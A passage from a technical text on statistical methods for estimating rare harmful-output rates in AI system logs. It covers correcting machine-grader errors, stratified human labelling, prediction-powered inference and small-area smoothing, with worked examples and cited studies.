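### Why the correction is fragile at low rates

In the running example, the correction subtracts 100 false positives from 118 flags per 100,000, so a small percentage error in the false-positive count causes a large percentage error in the remaining 18. The table shows how the corrected estimate changes with the specificity the evaluator assumes, given a reported rate of 118 and a sensitivity of 90%.

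| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 99.88% | −2 |
| 99.89% | 9 |
| 99.90% (correct) | 20 |
| 99.91% | 31 |
| 99.95% | 76 |
| 100% | 131 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in specificity moves the estimate by 11 per 100,000, more than half the true rate. Sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% changes the estimate only from 20 to 22.5 per 100,000.

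Measuring a specificity of 99.9% with a standard error of 0.005 percentage points requires about 400,000 responses known to be harmless. Even then, the corrected rate has a standard error of at least 5.6 per 100,000. If people correctly graded 50,000 random turns without the machine, the standard error would be only slightly larger, at 6.3 per 100,000. If they graded 400,000 random turns, it would be 2.2.

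The evaluator can't save this effort by assuming that unchecked turns from the log are harmless. The grader would flag 118 per 100,000 of them, and if the evaluator counted all of those flags as false positives, the corrected estimate would be exactly zero.

Smaller calibration sets often give impossible answers. With 10,000 known-harmless responses, the evaluator expects ten false positives, but about 30% of such sets contain 12 or more, which makes the corrected rate negative. Evaluators usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study that used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of reviewer comments on scientific papers were similar. The grader wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs in the calibration set, so the corrected rate was zero whenever the reported rate fell below 3.2%. But 3 errors in 94 are compatible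 with a false-positive rate from about 0.7% to 9%, so a zero produced this way is weak evidence that the thing being counted is rare.

Any interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced an apparent difference between two test conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, and the interval for the difference included zero once it accounted for this uncertainty.

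Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected machine grader gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels to estimate the rate directly, assuming the machine can grade unlimited responses. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. In the running example, the grader's false-positive rate is 100 per 100,000, and it would need to be below about 14 per 100,000 to meet the condition.

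One solution is to apply the correction only where harm is common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm, does this because only about one report in 1,000 is relevant, and at that rate the corrected count is meaningless. It first screens for likely reports, about 78% of which are relevant, and applies the correction only to the reports that pass the screen.

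In the running example, 1.6% of outputs in the high-risk stratum from the previous section are harmful. The grader would flag 1.54%, and an error of 0.01 percentage points in its specificity would change the corrected rate by less than 1% of its value. But a fifth of the harmful outputs are in the low-risk stratum. The grader would flag 104 per 100,000 outputs there when the true rate is 4 per 100,000, so people would still have to grade that part of the sample.

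Changes in the rate are also easier to estimate than the rate itself. If the grader's error rates are the same in two weeks, the false positives nearly cancel when one reported rate is subtracted from the other, and the true change is the reported change divided by Se + Sp − 1. A fall in the reported rate from 118 to 109 then implies a fall of 10 in the true rate, and the evaluator doesn't need a precise figure for the specificity. But even a 0.01-point drop in specificity between the two weeks would hide the whole improvement.

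### Using error rates measured elsewhere

The correction is attractive mainly because the evaluator can reuse the calibration set. Labelling 400,000 responses might be worthwhile if the resulting error rates applied to every later week and every new model. Reusing those rates requires the modelling assumption that the grader flags the same share of harmful responses, and the same share of harmless ones, in the calibration set and in the traffic it grades.

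The assumption allows the calibration set to contain a larger share of harmful responses than the traffic does. Lee and colleagues showed this in a simulation where the true rate was 50% and the rate in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. The corrected estimate remained unbiased because the grader's error rates were the same in both. An evaluator can therefore measure sensitivity on deliberately collected harmful examples, since finding enough of them in random turns would be very slow. But randomly sampling the traffic doesn't guarantee that the grader's error rates on those examples apply to the traffic.

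*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when an evaluator calibrates a grader on one model and uses it on another. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. A third model, the grader, read their reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The study used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The correction used grader error rates measured only on Qwen's answers, as a company might do when a new model replaces one it has already studied.

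The results for the new model were badly wrong in biology when Mistral Large was the grader. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

| Biology questions | Gemma's accuracy | Gemma minus Qwen, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 76.6% | +4.8 |
| Machine grades, uncorrected | 69.9% | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | −33.0 |

The corrected interval for the last difference ran from −49 to −19. It excluded zero but had the wrong sign, and the corrected estimate was further from the truth than the one from the uncorrected grades. Calibrating on each model separately removed this false confidence but widened the interval to between −64 and +53.

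Fiedler recommends checking Se + Sp − 1 (Youden's J) for each model. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, which was a clear warning. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. But the correction still gave a difference of −8.9 points between the models, with an interval that excluded zero, when the true difference was 0.3. Fiedler therefore treats a clear difference in J as a warning sign, but does not take a small difference as proof that sharing is safe.

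For rare harms, nearly all of this bias comes from the specificity. If a new model's writing style raises the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11%, the corrected estimate will be 31 per 100,000 when the true rate is still 20. Detecting such a small difference would require more labeled harmless outputs than measuring the specificity originally did.

New kinds of harm can break the assumption too. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at recognising explicit harms such as violence. If a model starts to give dangerous financial advice, a sensitivity measured on violent content would therefore be too high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) likewise found, in human-checked tests of attacks on models, that graders' accuracy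 varied with the attack, the model and the type of harm. Error rates also depend on the grader's instructions and on what it can read, such as the model's hidden reasoning, so a change to either requires a new calibration.

An unrepresentative calibration set can also bias the estimate. Suppose 1% of harmless turns are borderline, such as questions about poisons, and the grader flags 7% of these but 0.03% of the other harmless turns. Its overall false-positive rate is then about 0.1%, as before. If the calibration set contains only clear cases, the measured rate is 0.03%, and the corrected estimate is about 97 per 100,000, nearly five times the true rate. If it contains only borderline cases, the measured rate is 7%, and the corrected estimate is negative.

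As a partial remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group and then combining the results. This needs more labels, and it works only if the evaluator knows which features affect the grader. Dobi and colleagues instead measure the error rates on a random subsample of their daily sample, so the rates come from the same traffic as the estimate they correct. They normally publish the uncorrected figure, and apply the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the reported rate or the grader's bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect. An evaluator with human labels for a random sample of outputs can also use them to correct the estimate directly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method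 has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

### When the grader reports no failures

A grader can also miss most failures. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model graded test conversations with the agent, and an automated gate decided whether each one passed. Human reviewers then read the full transcripts. In the first batch, they found nine recurring problems, two of which the gate had caught. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, but the reviewers found 23 distinct defects.

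The correction cannot recover the true rate from a reported rate of zero, because the numerator becomes Sp − 1, which is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. With a reported rate above zero, the correction can be large but very uncertain. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the gate failed 10% of conversations and caught about a fifth of the defects, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the exact sensitivity and on the specificity, which they did not measure. They call this calculation illustrative, partly because they counted recurring problems rather than individual turns.

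The gate's failure is weaker evidence that language models cannot notice defects than the headline result suggests. In a set of 220 conversations, the grading model noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed none of them because it responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. The scoring scheme had no category for errors in the shopping cart or in confirming an order, so nearly all such notes were filed under "brand voice". The conversations were also generated for testing and included many of the complicated orders that the gate handled worst, so it would probably miss a smaller share of defects in real traffic.

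A reported zero is more useful if the evaluator has measured the grader's sensitivity separately. The reported rate is at least the true rate times the sensitivity, so the true rate is at most the reported rate divided by the sensitivity, whatever the specificity. If a grader with a sensitivity of 90% flags none of 50,000 random turns, the rule of three puts the reported rate below 6 per 100,000 and the true rate below 6.7 per 100,000. With a sensitivity of 20%, the limit on the true rate rises to 30 per 100,000. The coffee agent's gate caught none of the 23 defects in the second batch, so its sensitivity there could be zero, and its clean report sets no upper limit on the true rate.

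Gold labels also contain errors. When two people independently labelled 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. If both reviewers miss real defects, the calibration set will contain harmful cases labelled harmless. A grader that correctly flags these cases will appear less specific than it is, and the corrected rate will be too low.

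To learn what a grader misses, people have to read turns that it did not flag. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians reviewed 600 randomly drawn conversations with a mental-health chatbot, without knowing which ones an automatic system for detecting users at risk had flagged. The study reports an upper limit of 3/600, meaning the system could have missed a risk in up to 0.5% of all conversations. That limit is 25 times the rate of all harmful turns in the running example.

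## Correcting machine grades with randomly chosen human labels

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the grader's error rates in a calibration set also hold for the traffic being measured. An evaluator can avoid this assumption by drawing a random sample of that traffic, having people label it, and measuring how far off the machine's grades are on average.

### The difference estimator

Suppose the machine grades all N turns in the log and people label a simple random sample of n. Let Ŷᵢ be the machine's grade for turn i and Yᵢ the human label, which counts as the truth. The error Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ is 1 for a harmful turn that the machine missed, −1 for a false positive and 0 for a correct grade. The difference estimator is

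estimate = average of Ŷ over the log + average of (Y − Ŷ) over the labelled sample

The first term is a fixed number, because the machine has graded every turn. The second varies with the draw. Every turn is equally likely to be in the sample, so over all possible samples the second term averages to the mean error in the whole log. The estimate therefore averages to

average of Ŷ + average of (Y − Ŷ) = average of Y, which is the true rate.

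The proof assumes nothing about the grader's accuracy. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (Ferreira, 2025) gives the version for unequal sampling probabilities, which divides each labelled error by the turn's inclusion probability.

Even a grader that is wrong about every turn leaves the estimate unbiased. In the six-turn log, where D and F are harmful, such a grader flags the other four turns, giving a machine-graded rate of 2/3. If people label D and F, the average error is 1, and adding it gives an estimate of 5/3. The eight pairs with one harmful turn give 2/3, and the six pairs with none give −1/3. The 15 estimates average 1/3, the true rate, but each is off by at least 1/3.

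Mozer gives the variance under simple random sampling:

variance = (1 − n/N) × Sₑ²/n

This is the formula for a simple random sample, with the variance of the errors, Sₑ², in place of the variance of the outcomes. When mistakes and harmful turns are both rare, Sₑ² is almost equal to the share of turns that the machine grades wrongly, and the variance of the outcomes is almost equal to the share of turns that are harmful. So the correction is more precise than the human labels alone only if the whole log contains fewer machine mistakes than harmful turns.

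The grader in the running example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, fails this test. It makes 9,998 false positives and misses 200 harmful turns, so it makes 10,198 mistakes when only 2,000 turns are harmful. The difference estimator therefore has about five times the variance of using the human labels alone. With 50,000 human labels, the standard error rises from 6.3 to 14.3 per 100,000. The difference estimator would have the lower variance only if the grader's false-positive rate were below about 18 per 100,000, rather than the actual 100.

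The correction can also make the estimate less precise when the outcome is common. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated a true rate of 30% with human labels for 50 of 500 items. In two of three settings, the corrected estimate had a larger typical error than the estimate from the 50 labels alone (0.089 against 0.065, and 0.108 against 0.063).

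The guarantee depends on how the evaluator chose the labelled turns. *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (Shirota, 2026) shows that a correction weighted by known inclusion probabilities is exactly unbiased for averages and similar quantities. If turns had unequal chances of selection and the correction ignores this, the estimate can have some bias that the standard error does not reflect. The same version of the grader must also grade every turn. Mozer warns that providers update language models without notice. If one version graded the labelled turns and a later version graded the rest, the correction uses the earlier version's errors to adjust the later version's grades.

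### Tuning how much the machine's grades count

The evaluator can give the machine's grades less weight:

estimate = average of Y in the sample + λ × (average of Ŷ in the log − average of Ŷ in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the machine's grades, and setting it to 1 gives the difference estimator. If the sample contains a smaller share of flagged turns than the log does, it probably also contains too few harmful turns, so the formula raises the estimate. Survey statisticians call the formula the generalized regression estimator when λ is the slope from a regression of the human labels on the machine's grades.

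For a given λ, the variance is proportional to

S_Y² − 2λC + λ²S_Ŷ²

where S_Y² and S_Ŷ² are the variances of the human labels and the machine's grades, and C is their covariance. This is smallest when λ = C/S_Ŷ², and its value there is S_Y²(1 − R²), where R is the correlation between labels and grades.

In the running example, S_Y², S_Ŷ² and C are about 20, 118 and 18 per 100,000. The best λ is 18/118, or about 0.15, so each flag counts as about a seventh of a harmful turn. R² is 18²/(20 × 118), or about 0.14. Tuning cuts the variance by about 14% compared with using the human labels alone, which lowers the standard error from 6.3 to 5.9 per 100,000.

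For a rare harm, R² is roughly the grader's sensitivity times the share of its flags that are correct, which here is 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135. Halving the variance requires an R² of 0.5, so a grader with the same sensitivity would need 56% of its flags to be correct.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, express the gain as an effective sample size of n/(1 − R²). In the running example, 50,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 58,000. Wei and Zhu predicted 83 outcomes in two US surveys from people's demographic details, and the better predictors improved estimates of averages as much as adding 7% to 12% more respondents would have.

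### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers know these estimators by other names. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, acknowledge that their estimator of an average is the difference estimator, and they call the average-error term the rectifier. *PPI++* (2023) adds the tuning parameter λ. Mozer shows that the result has the same formula as the generalized regression estimator, with λ as the regression slope. The newer work also covers medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

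The two frameworks differ in their target, which changes the variance. For survey statisticians, who estimate the rate in this particular log, the machine's average over the log has no sampling error. Prediction-powered inference usually estimates the average of the process behind the log, so its variance has a second term:

variance = σₑ²/n + σ_Ŷ²/N

Here σₑ² and σ_Ŷ² are the variances of the errors and the predictions under the process. This version of the formula treats the labelled and unlabelled turns as separate samples. With 50,000 labels and 10 million turns, the second term adds less than 1% to the variance. That term would matter if the machine had graded only a few times as many turns as people had. In the survey framework, that case is a two-phase design, in which a large first sample gets machine grades and a smaller sample drawn from it gets human labels.

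### When the same labels train or tune the grader

The proof of unbiasedness assumes that the machine's grades are fixed before the random sample is drawn. If the labelled turns were also used to train the grader, the grader will make fewer mistakes on them than on the rest of the log. In the extreme case, a grader that memorises its training labels has a measured error of zero, so the "corrected" estimate equals the machine's raw rate. Rewriting a grader's prompt after reading its mistakes on the labelled turns can cause the same problem.

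The remedy is sample splitting, also called cross-fitting:

1. Divide the labelled turns at random into two halves.
2. Train the grader on the first half, have it grade the log, and measure its average error on the second half.
3. Swap the halves and repeat.
4. Average the two corrected estimates.

Neither grader has seen the labels that measure its errors, and every label still contributes to the final estimate.

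Choosing λ from the labels raises a smaller version of this problem. Tuning is guaranteed to do no worse than the labels alone only as the number of labels becomes very large. Mani, Xu and colleagues (*No Free Lunch*, 2025) calculated the exact variance for finite samples when half of the labels are used to set λ for the other half. The error in estimating λ adds variance, and if the grades are unrelated to the truth, the tuned estimate is always worse than the labels alone. For normally distributed data without splitting, tuning helps only if the correlation between grades and labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.24 with 20 labels.

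An evaluator who sets λ without splitting may miss the added variance, because the usual formula always gives a smaller standard error than the labels alone would. In an experiment with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

This matters even in a random sample of 50,000 because, for a rare harm, the effect depends on the number of harmful turns that the grader flagged, and the sample contains only about nine. For the running example, the formula from Mani and colleagues gives a gain of about 10% rather than 14%.

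### Labelling flagged and unflagged turns separately

The same grades are much more useful if the evaluator uses them before choosing which turns people will label. Ferreira notes that post-stratification, which sorts a sample into groups after the draw and weights each group by its known size, is a special case of the generalized regression estimator. So when the machine grade is a yes-or-no flag, the tuned estimate is the same weighted average that a stratified sample would use, with the flagged and unflagged turns as the two groups.

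This form shows why tuning gains so little. A random sample of 50,000 turns contains only about 59 flagged ones. The evaluator has to use those labels to estimate what share of all 11,798 flags are correct, and they account for 88% of the variance. The evaluator can fix this by treating flagged and unflagged turns as separate strata and sampling randomly from each.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
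| Turns | 11,798 | 9,988,202 |
| Harmful turns | 1,800 | 200 |
| Harmful share | 15.3% | 0.002% |
| Standard deviation | 0.360 | 0.0045 |
| Share of log × standard deviation | 0.00042 | 0.00447 |
| Labels under Neyman allocation | 4,300 | 45,700 |

Under Neyman allocation, the variance is the square of the sum of the figures in the fifth row, divided by the number of labels. That is 0.00489²/50,000, which gives a standard error of 2.2 per 100,000. A simple random sample has a variance of 0.0002/50,000, about eight times as large.

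| Use of the machine's grades | Standard error per 100,000 | Variance relative to ignoring them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 1 |
| Difference estimator | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Tuned estimator | 5.9 | 0.86 |
| Strata for choosing turns to label | 2.2 | 0.12 |

All four rows use 50,000 human labels and give valid estimates no matter how bad the grader is. So for a rare harm, predictions help far more in choosing which turns to label than in adjusting the estimate afterwards.

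In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) develop the general method, which applies the difference estimator within strata that may be defined by the machine's predictions. They prove that it is unbiased and that the best allocation gives more labels to strata where the machine's errors vary more. If the strata are the flagged and unflagged turns, every turn in a stratum has the same grade, so the grades cancel out of the formula.

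In their simulations, most of the benefit came from stratifying, and unequal sampling rates added only modestly to it. In the running example, most of the benefit comes from sampling flagged turns about 80 times as heavily as unflagged ones, since sampling both strata at the same rate gives only the 14% reduction. The variance of the errors differed between the simulated strata by at most a factor of 100, but it differs between flagged and unflagged turns by a factor of about 6,500.

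The evaluator can have the machine grade a random million turns instead of the entire log. People then label all of the roughly 1,180 turns it flags and about 48,800 of the others. This gives a standard error of about 2.4 per 100,000, only slightly higher than before. The labellers should see flagged and unflagged turns mixed together, without the machine's grades.

As with any stratified sample for a rare harm, the standard error doesn't fully describe the uncertainty. The evaluator expects to find only 0.9 harmful turns among the 45,700 unflagged turns labeled, and about 40% of samples contain none. In those samples, adding exact intervals for the two strata gives a guaranteed range of roughly 17 to 29 per 100,000. A simple random sample with ten harmful turns gives 10 to 37.

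Having people label every flagged turn is a good alternative. It leaves 38,200 labels for the unflagged turns and raises the standard error slightly, to 2.3, but it makes the flagged part of the estimate an exact count of 1,800, so only the unflagged part needs an interval. If people find no harm among the unflagged turns they read, the guaranteed range is 18 to 28 per 100,000, slightly narrower than under Neyman allocation.

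A grader that is good for choosing which turns people should label may be bad at measuring the rate. Suppose a second grader has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99%. It flags about 1,020 turns per 100,000, which is 51 times the true rate. But stratifying the sample by its flags reduces the standard error to 1.3 per 100,000, because it misses only 20 harmful turns instead of 200. People can identify false positives by reading the flagged turns, but missed harmful turns are hard to find among millions of others.

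The guaranteed range does not improve in the same way. Neyman allocation for the second grader leaves only 25,000 labels for unflagged turns. If none of those 25,000 turns is harmful, the upper limit is about 39 per 100,000, compared with 29 for the first grader.

### What each correction assumes

Chen and colleagues proved that the difference estimator is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction when both use human labels from a random sample of the traffic. Their simulations covered true rates from 10% to 90%, but the formulas also apply to rare harms. In the running example, the Rogan-Gladen correction has about 6.3 times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone, the difference estimator has 5.1 times, and the tuned difference estimator has 0.86 times.

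They also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using the human labels for a random 10% of each dataset. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with the difference estimator and 27 to 30 with its tuned version. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so the machine judges seem to have added nothing here.

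Fitting an explicit model of the grader's errors by maximum likelihood doesn't improve on tuning either. Chen and colleagues show that for yes-or-no grades the two are equivalent in large samples. A fitted model can do better only by adding information from outside the labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this by constraining the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Its method had lower variance than existing ones when labels were scarce, but it introduced a small bias.

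The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage when the labeled turns come from outside the traffic being measured, because it allows the true rate to differ between the two. The difference estimator, as Lee and colleagues point out, requires the grader's average error to be the same in both. That average depends on the true rate as well as the grader, because a higher rate means more harmful turns to miss and fewer harmless turns to flag wrongly.

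Fiedler shows that the tuned formula becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction if the evaluator applies it to labels from elsewhere and chooses λ to remove the bias. That λ is 1/(Se + Sp − 1), where Se and Sp are the machine grader's sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose the evaluator has human labels for a random sample from last week, when the true rate was 20 per 100,000, but only machine grades for this week. The table shows the average estimate for this week in two cases. In the first, the true rate doubles to 40. In the second, it stays at 20, but the grader's false-positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.12%.

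| Estimator | λ | True rate rises to 40 | True rate stays at 20, more false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's labels alone | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Tuned | 0.15 | 23 | 23 |
| Difference | 1 | 38 | 40 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.11 | 40 | 42 |

The tuned estimator is the most precise of the four with new random labels, but with old ones it hardly responds to a change in the rate. Rogan-Gladen is exactly right in the first case and the furthest off in the second. The machine's reported rate rises from 118 to between 136 and 138 in both cases, so an evaluator without new labels can hardly tell the two cases apart. The difference estimator and the tuned estimator are valid in either case if the evaluator labels a new random sample of this week's traffic.

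### Why a pooled correction can bias a comparison

A similar error can arise with new random labels when the evaluator compares two models. Suppose models A and B both produce harmful outputs at a rate of 20 per 100,000, but B's writing style raises the grader's false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.12%. The grader flags 118 per 100,000 for A and 138 for B. People label 25,000 random turns from each model, and the evaluator pools all 50,000 to calculate one average error.

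The average error is −98 for A and −118 for B, so the pooled correction is −108. The corrected rates are 10 for A and 30 for B, and B appears three times as harmful as A. The correction is right for the two models' combined traffic, but it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other. Mozer gives the general result, here for B's rate minus A's:

bias = average error for A − average error for B

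More labels do not reduce this bias, which is 20 per 100,000 here.

Correcting each model's rate with its own labels solves this, giving 20 for both on average. Comparisons between languages, user groups or versions of a system prompt also need separate labels for each group, since any of these differences can change how often the grader is wrong. Mozer suggests comparing the errors in the labelled samples and treating a large gap as an early warning. This check is weak for rare harms, because 25,000 labels from each model would include only about 25 false positives for A and 30 for B.

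Separate corrections worked well on one of Fiedler's two subjects. In mathematics, the true difference in accuracy between the two models was 0.3 percentage points, and the tuned estimate with Mistral Large as the grader was −0.9 (interval −8.4 to 5.9). In biology, the true difference was 4.8, but the estimate was 14.9 (interval 5.9 to 23.7). Fiedler therefore doubts any estimate from such a poor grader. But if the labelled questions were drawn at random, a poor grader should widen the interval without shifting it. The biology result could therefore be an unlucky draw, and the second grader's similar result adds little evidence because it used the same questions.

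Correcting each model's grades separately also leaves fewer labels per model. With 25,000 labels per model, the estimated difference between A and B has a standard error of about 30 per 100,000 using the difference estimator and 13 using the human labels alone. If the evaluator samples flagged and unflagged turns separately for each model, the standard error falls to 4.4.

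## Estimating small categories with a fitted model

Comparing two models halves the number of labels available for each. Dividing the labels among twenty languages or fifty kinds of harm can leave some categories with almost none. Suppose one language makes up 1% of the log in the running example, or 100,000 turns, and has the same harmful-output rate as the rest, 20 per 100,000. A simple random sample of 50,000 turns would include about 500 in that language. About 90% of such samples would contain no harmful turns in that language, and the standard error of the estimated rate would be 63 per 100,000, three times the rate itself. By the rule of three, 500 harmless turns show only that the rate is below 600 per 100,000.

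### More labels, more weeks or a model

The evaluator can label more turns in the language. With 20,000 labels, the standard error falls to about 9 per 100,000, but doing this for 20 such languages would take 400,000 labels. Machine flags can reduce this work. If the grader from the previous section performs as well in this language as in others, it flags about 118 turns there. Labeling all of those by hand, plus 2,400 random unflagged turns, gives about the same standard error. But the unflagged sample would usually contain no harm, and the rule of three would still give an upper bound of 125 missed harmful turns per 100,000.

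Pooling 40 weeks of ordinary samples also gives 20,000 labels, with no extra work. The result is a valid estimate of the average rate over those 40 weeks, but the developer may have replaced the model several times in that period. Kawano and colleagues note that Pinterest's measurement system uses larger samples and pools data across weeks when outcomes are rare.

Both are direct estimates, which use only labels from the category itself. The remaining option is to fit a statistical model that also uses information from other categories. Survey statisticians call this small area estimation, even when the "areas" are languages or products.

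### How the Fay-Herriot model works

Fay and Herriot published the standard method in 1979, for estimating incomes in small places. It needs only a direct estimate and a standard error for each category, and it combines two assumptions:

direct estimate = true rate + sampling error, with variance d

true rate = prediction + category effect, with variance σ²

The random draw justifies most of the first line, and the second line is the fitted model. The prediction comes from a regression across all categories on something the evaluator knows about each one, such as the share of its turns that a machine grader flags. The category effect is whatever the regression doesn't explain, and the model treats these effects as independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

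The final estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = γ × direct estimate + (1 − γ) × prediction, where γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

This weight minimises the expected squared error if the assumptions hold. A weight w on the direct estimate gives an expected squared error of w²d + (1 − w)²σ², which is smallest when w = σ²/(σ² + d).

Suppose the direct estimate for a category is 60 per 100,000 with a standard error of 40, roughly what two harmful turns among 3,500 labels would give. The regression predicts 20, and the spread between categories, σ, is also 20. The weight on the direct estimate is

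γ = 20²/(20² + 40²) = 400/2,000 = 0.2

and the final estimate is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28 per 100,000. Its expected squared error under the model is σ²d/(σ² + d) = 320, so its standard error is about 18, less than half that of the direct estimate. The prediction alone would have a standard error of 20, so the category's own labels have added very little.

The model's 95% interval runs from below zero to 63 per 100,000. An exact binomial interval for two harmful turns out of 3,500 is 7 to 206 per 100,000. The exact interval is valid for any true rate, while the model's narrower interval depends on the second assumption.

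In practice, the evaluator must also estimate the spread σ by checking how much more the direct estimates vary than sampling error alone would explain. This is hard when the estimates are noisy. With 20 categories that each have a standard error of 40 and a true spread of 20, the direct estimates vary less than expected from sampling error alone in about 29% of samples. In those samples, the simplest method sets σ to zero and gives every category its prediction, regardless of its labels. Kawano and colleagues use a Bayesian version, which averages over the plausible values of σ.

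### A dangerous category can look ordinary

If the true rate in the category is 100 per 100,000, the direct estimate averages 100, but the smoothed estimate averages 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36. The smoothed estimate varies by only about 8 from one sample to another, so it is consistently too low, and the model's 95% interval almost never contains 100. Under the model, a true rate of 100 is four standard deviations above the prediction, so the method attributes the high direct estimate mostly to chance. This is a serious defect for an audit meant to find dangerous categories.

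The problem is worse for rare harms than the worked case suggests. Evaluators usually calculate the standard error from the category's own labels and treat it as known, but it rises with the number of harmful turns found. The table shows the effect with 3,500 labels when the prediction and the spread both stay at 20 per 100,000. The last column shows the standard error calculated from the predicted rate instead, which is 24 per 100,000 however many harmful turns are found.

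| Harmful turns found | Direct estimate | Smoothed, standard error from own labels | Smoothed, standard error from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 57 | 27 | 35 |
| 5 | 143 | 31 | 71 |
| 35 | 1,000 | 34 | 424 |

In the third column, a category where 1% of sampled turns are harmful gets an estimate of 34 per 100,000, hardly more than the estimate for a category with two harmful turns. A category with no harmful turns gets an estimated standard error of zero and therefore a weight of 1, so its estimate is exactly zero. An evaluator would want the opposite in both cases. Kawano and colleagues mention another version for yes-or-no outcomes that smooths the rates on a logit scale (the logarithm of the odds). On that scale, the sampling variance falls as harmful turns accumulate, which removes the ceiling on the estimates, but a count of zero still needs separate treatment.

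The evaluator can also limit how far smoothing moves an estimate, for example to one standard error from the direct estimate. The worked case still gives 28, since this limit allows anything down to 20. But the estimate for the category with a true rate of 100 now averages about 64 instead of 36, while the estimate for an ordinary category with a true rate of 20 rises by less than 2 on average. Publishing the direct estimates next to the smoothed ones is a simpler protection. A large gap between them is a reason to label more turns in that category.

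### Prediction-powered smoothing

Kawano, Li and Parker combine this model with the corrected machine grades of the previous section. Their method, prediction-powered smoothing, replaces each category's plain direct estimate with the tuned estimator. Machine predictions on individual units reduce the sampling variance d, and their category averages enter the regression, which improves the prediction that the estimate moves towards. An extension uses a taxonomy, such as task types grouped into benchmarks, so that each category's estimate draws most on the categories closest to it.

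They tested the method on two datasets in which every outcome is known, drawing 100 random samples from each and comparing the estimates with the true values. The first dataset has 9,324 benchmark questions in 34 task types, and the goal is to estimate how accurately Microsoft's phi-4 model answers each type. A 10% sample gives about 27 labels per type. The machine predictions came from earlier models' results on the same questions, using either the results of a mathematics model, those of a small general model, or the share of all earlier models that answered correctly ("historical difficulty"). The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points.

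| Method | Specialist | General model | Historical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate, no predictions | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Difference estimator | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Tuned estimator | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, with taxonomy | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

The best result, an error of 5.9 points, is close to the 5.6 that the direct estimate achieves with twice as many labels. Pooling alone, which moves every direct estimate towards one common average without using predictions, reduced the error only from 8.2 to 8.0. The largest gains generally came from the category-level averages of the predictions. The specialist and the general model were about equally good at predicting individual answers, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33, but the general model's averages helped far more. Evaluators therefore can't use a grader's accuracy on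 single turns to judge how much it will help with smoothing.

The second dataset is PRISM, a collection of user-rated conversations that Kawano and colleagues also used to demonstrate selection bias. This time they sampled at random. They treated the responses as the traffic of one service and estimated average satisfaction in 63 categories, one for each combination of 21 language models and three conversation types. A small AI judge predicted every rating, for about six dollars in total. With 10% of the ratings, the direct estimate had a typical error of 2.5 points on the 100-point scale. Smoothing with the judge's scores alone reduced this to 2.3. Adding facts about each response, such as its length and whether the user had chosen it, reduced it to 1.5, lower than the 1.7 for a direct estimate with twice as many ratings. But a user's choice of response is close to a rating, and an evaluator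 of harmful outputs may have nothing as informative.

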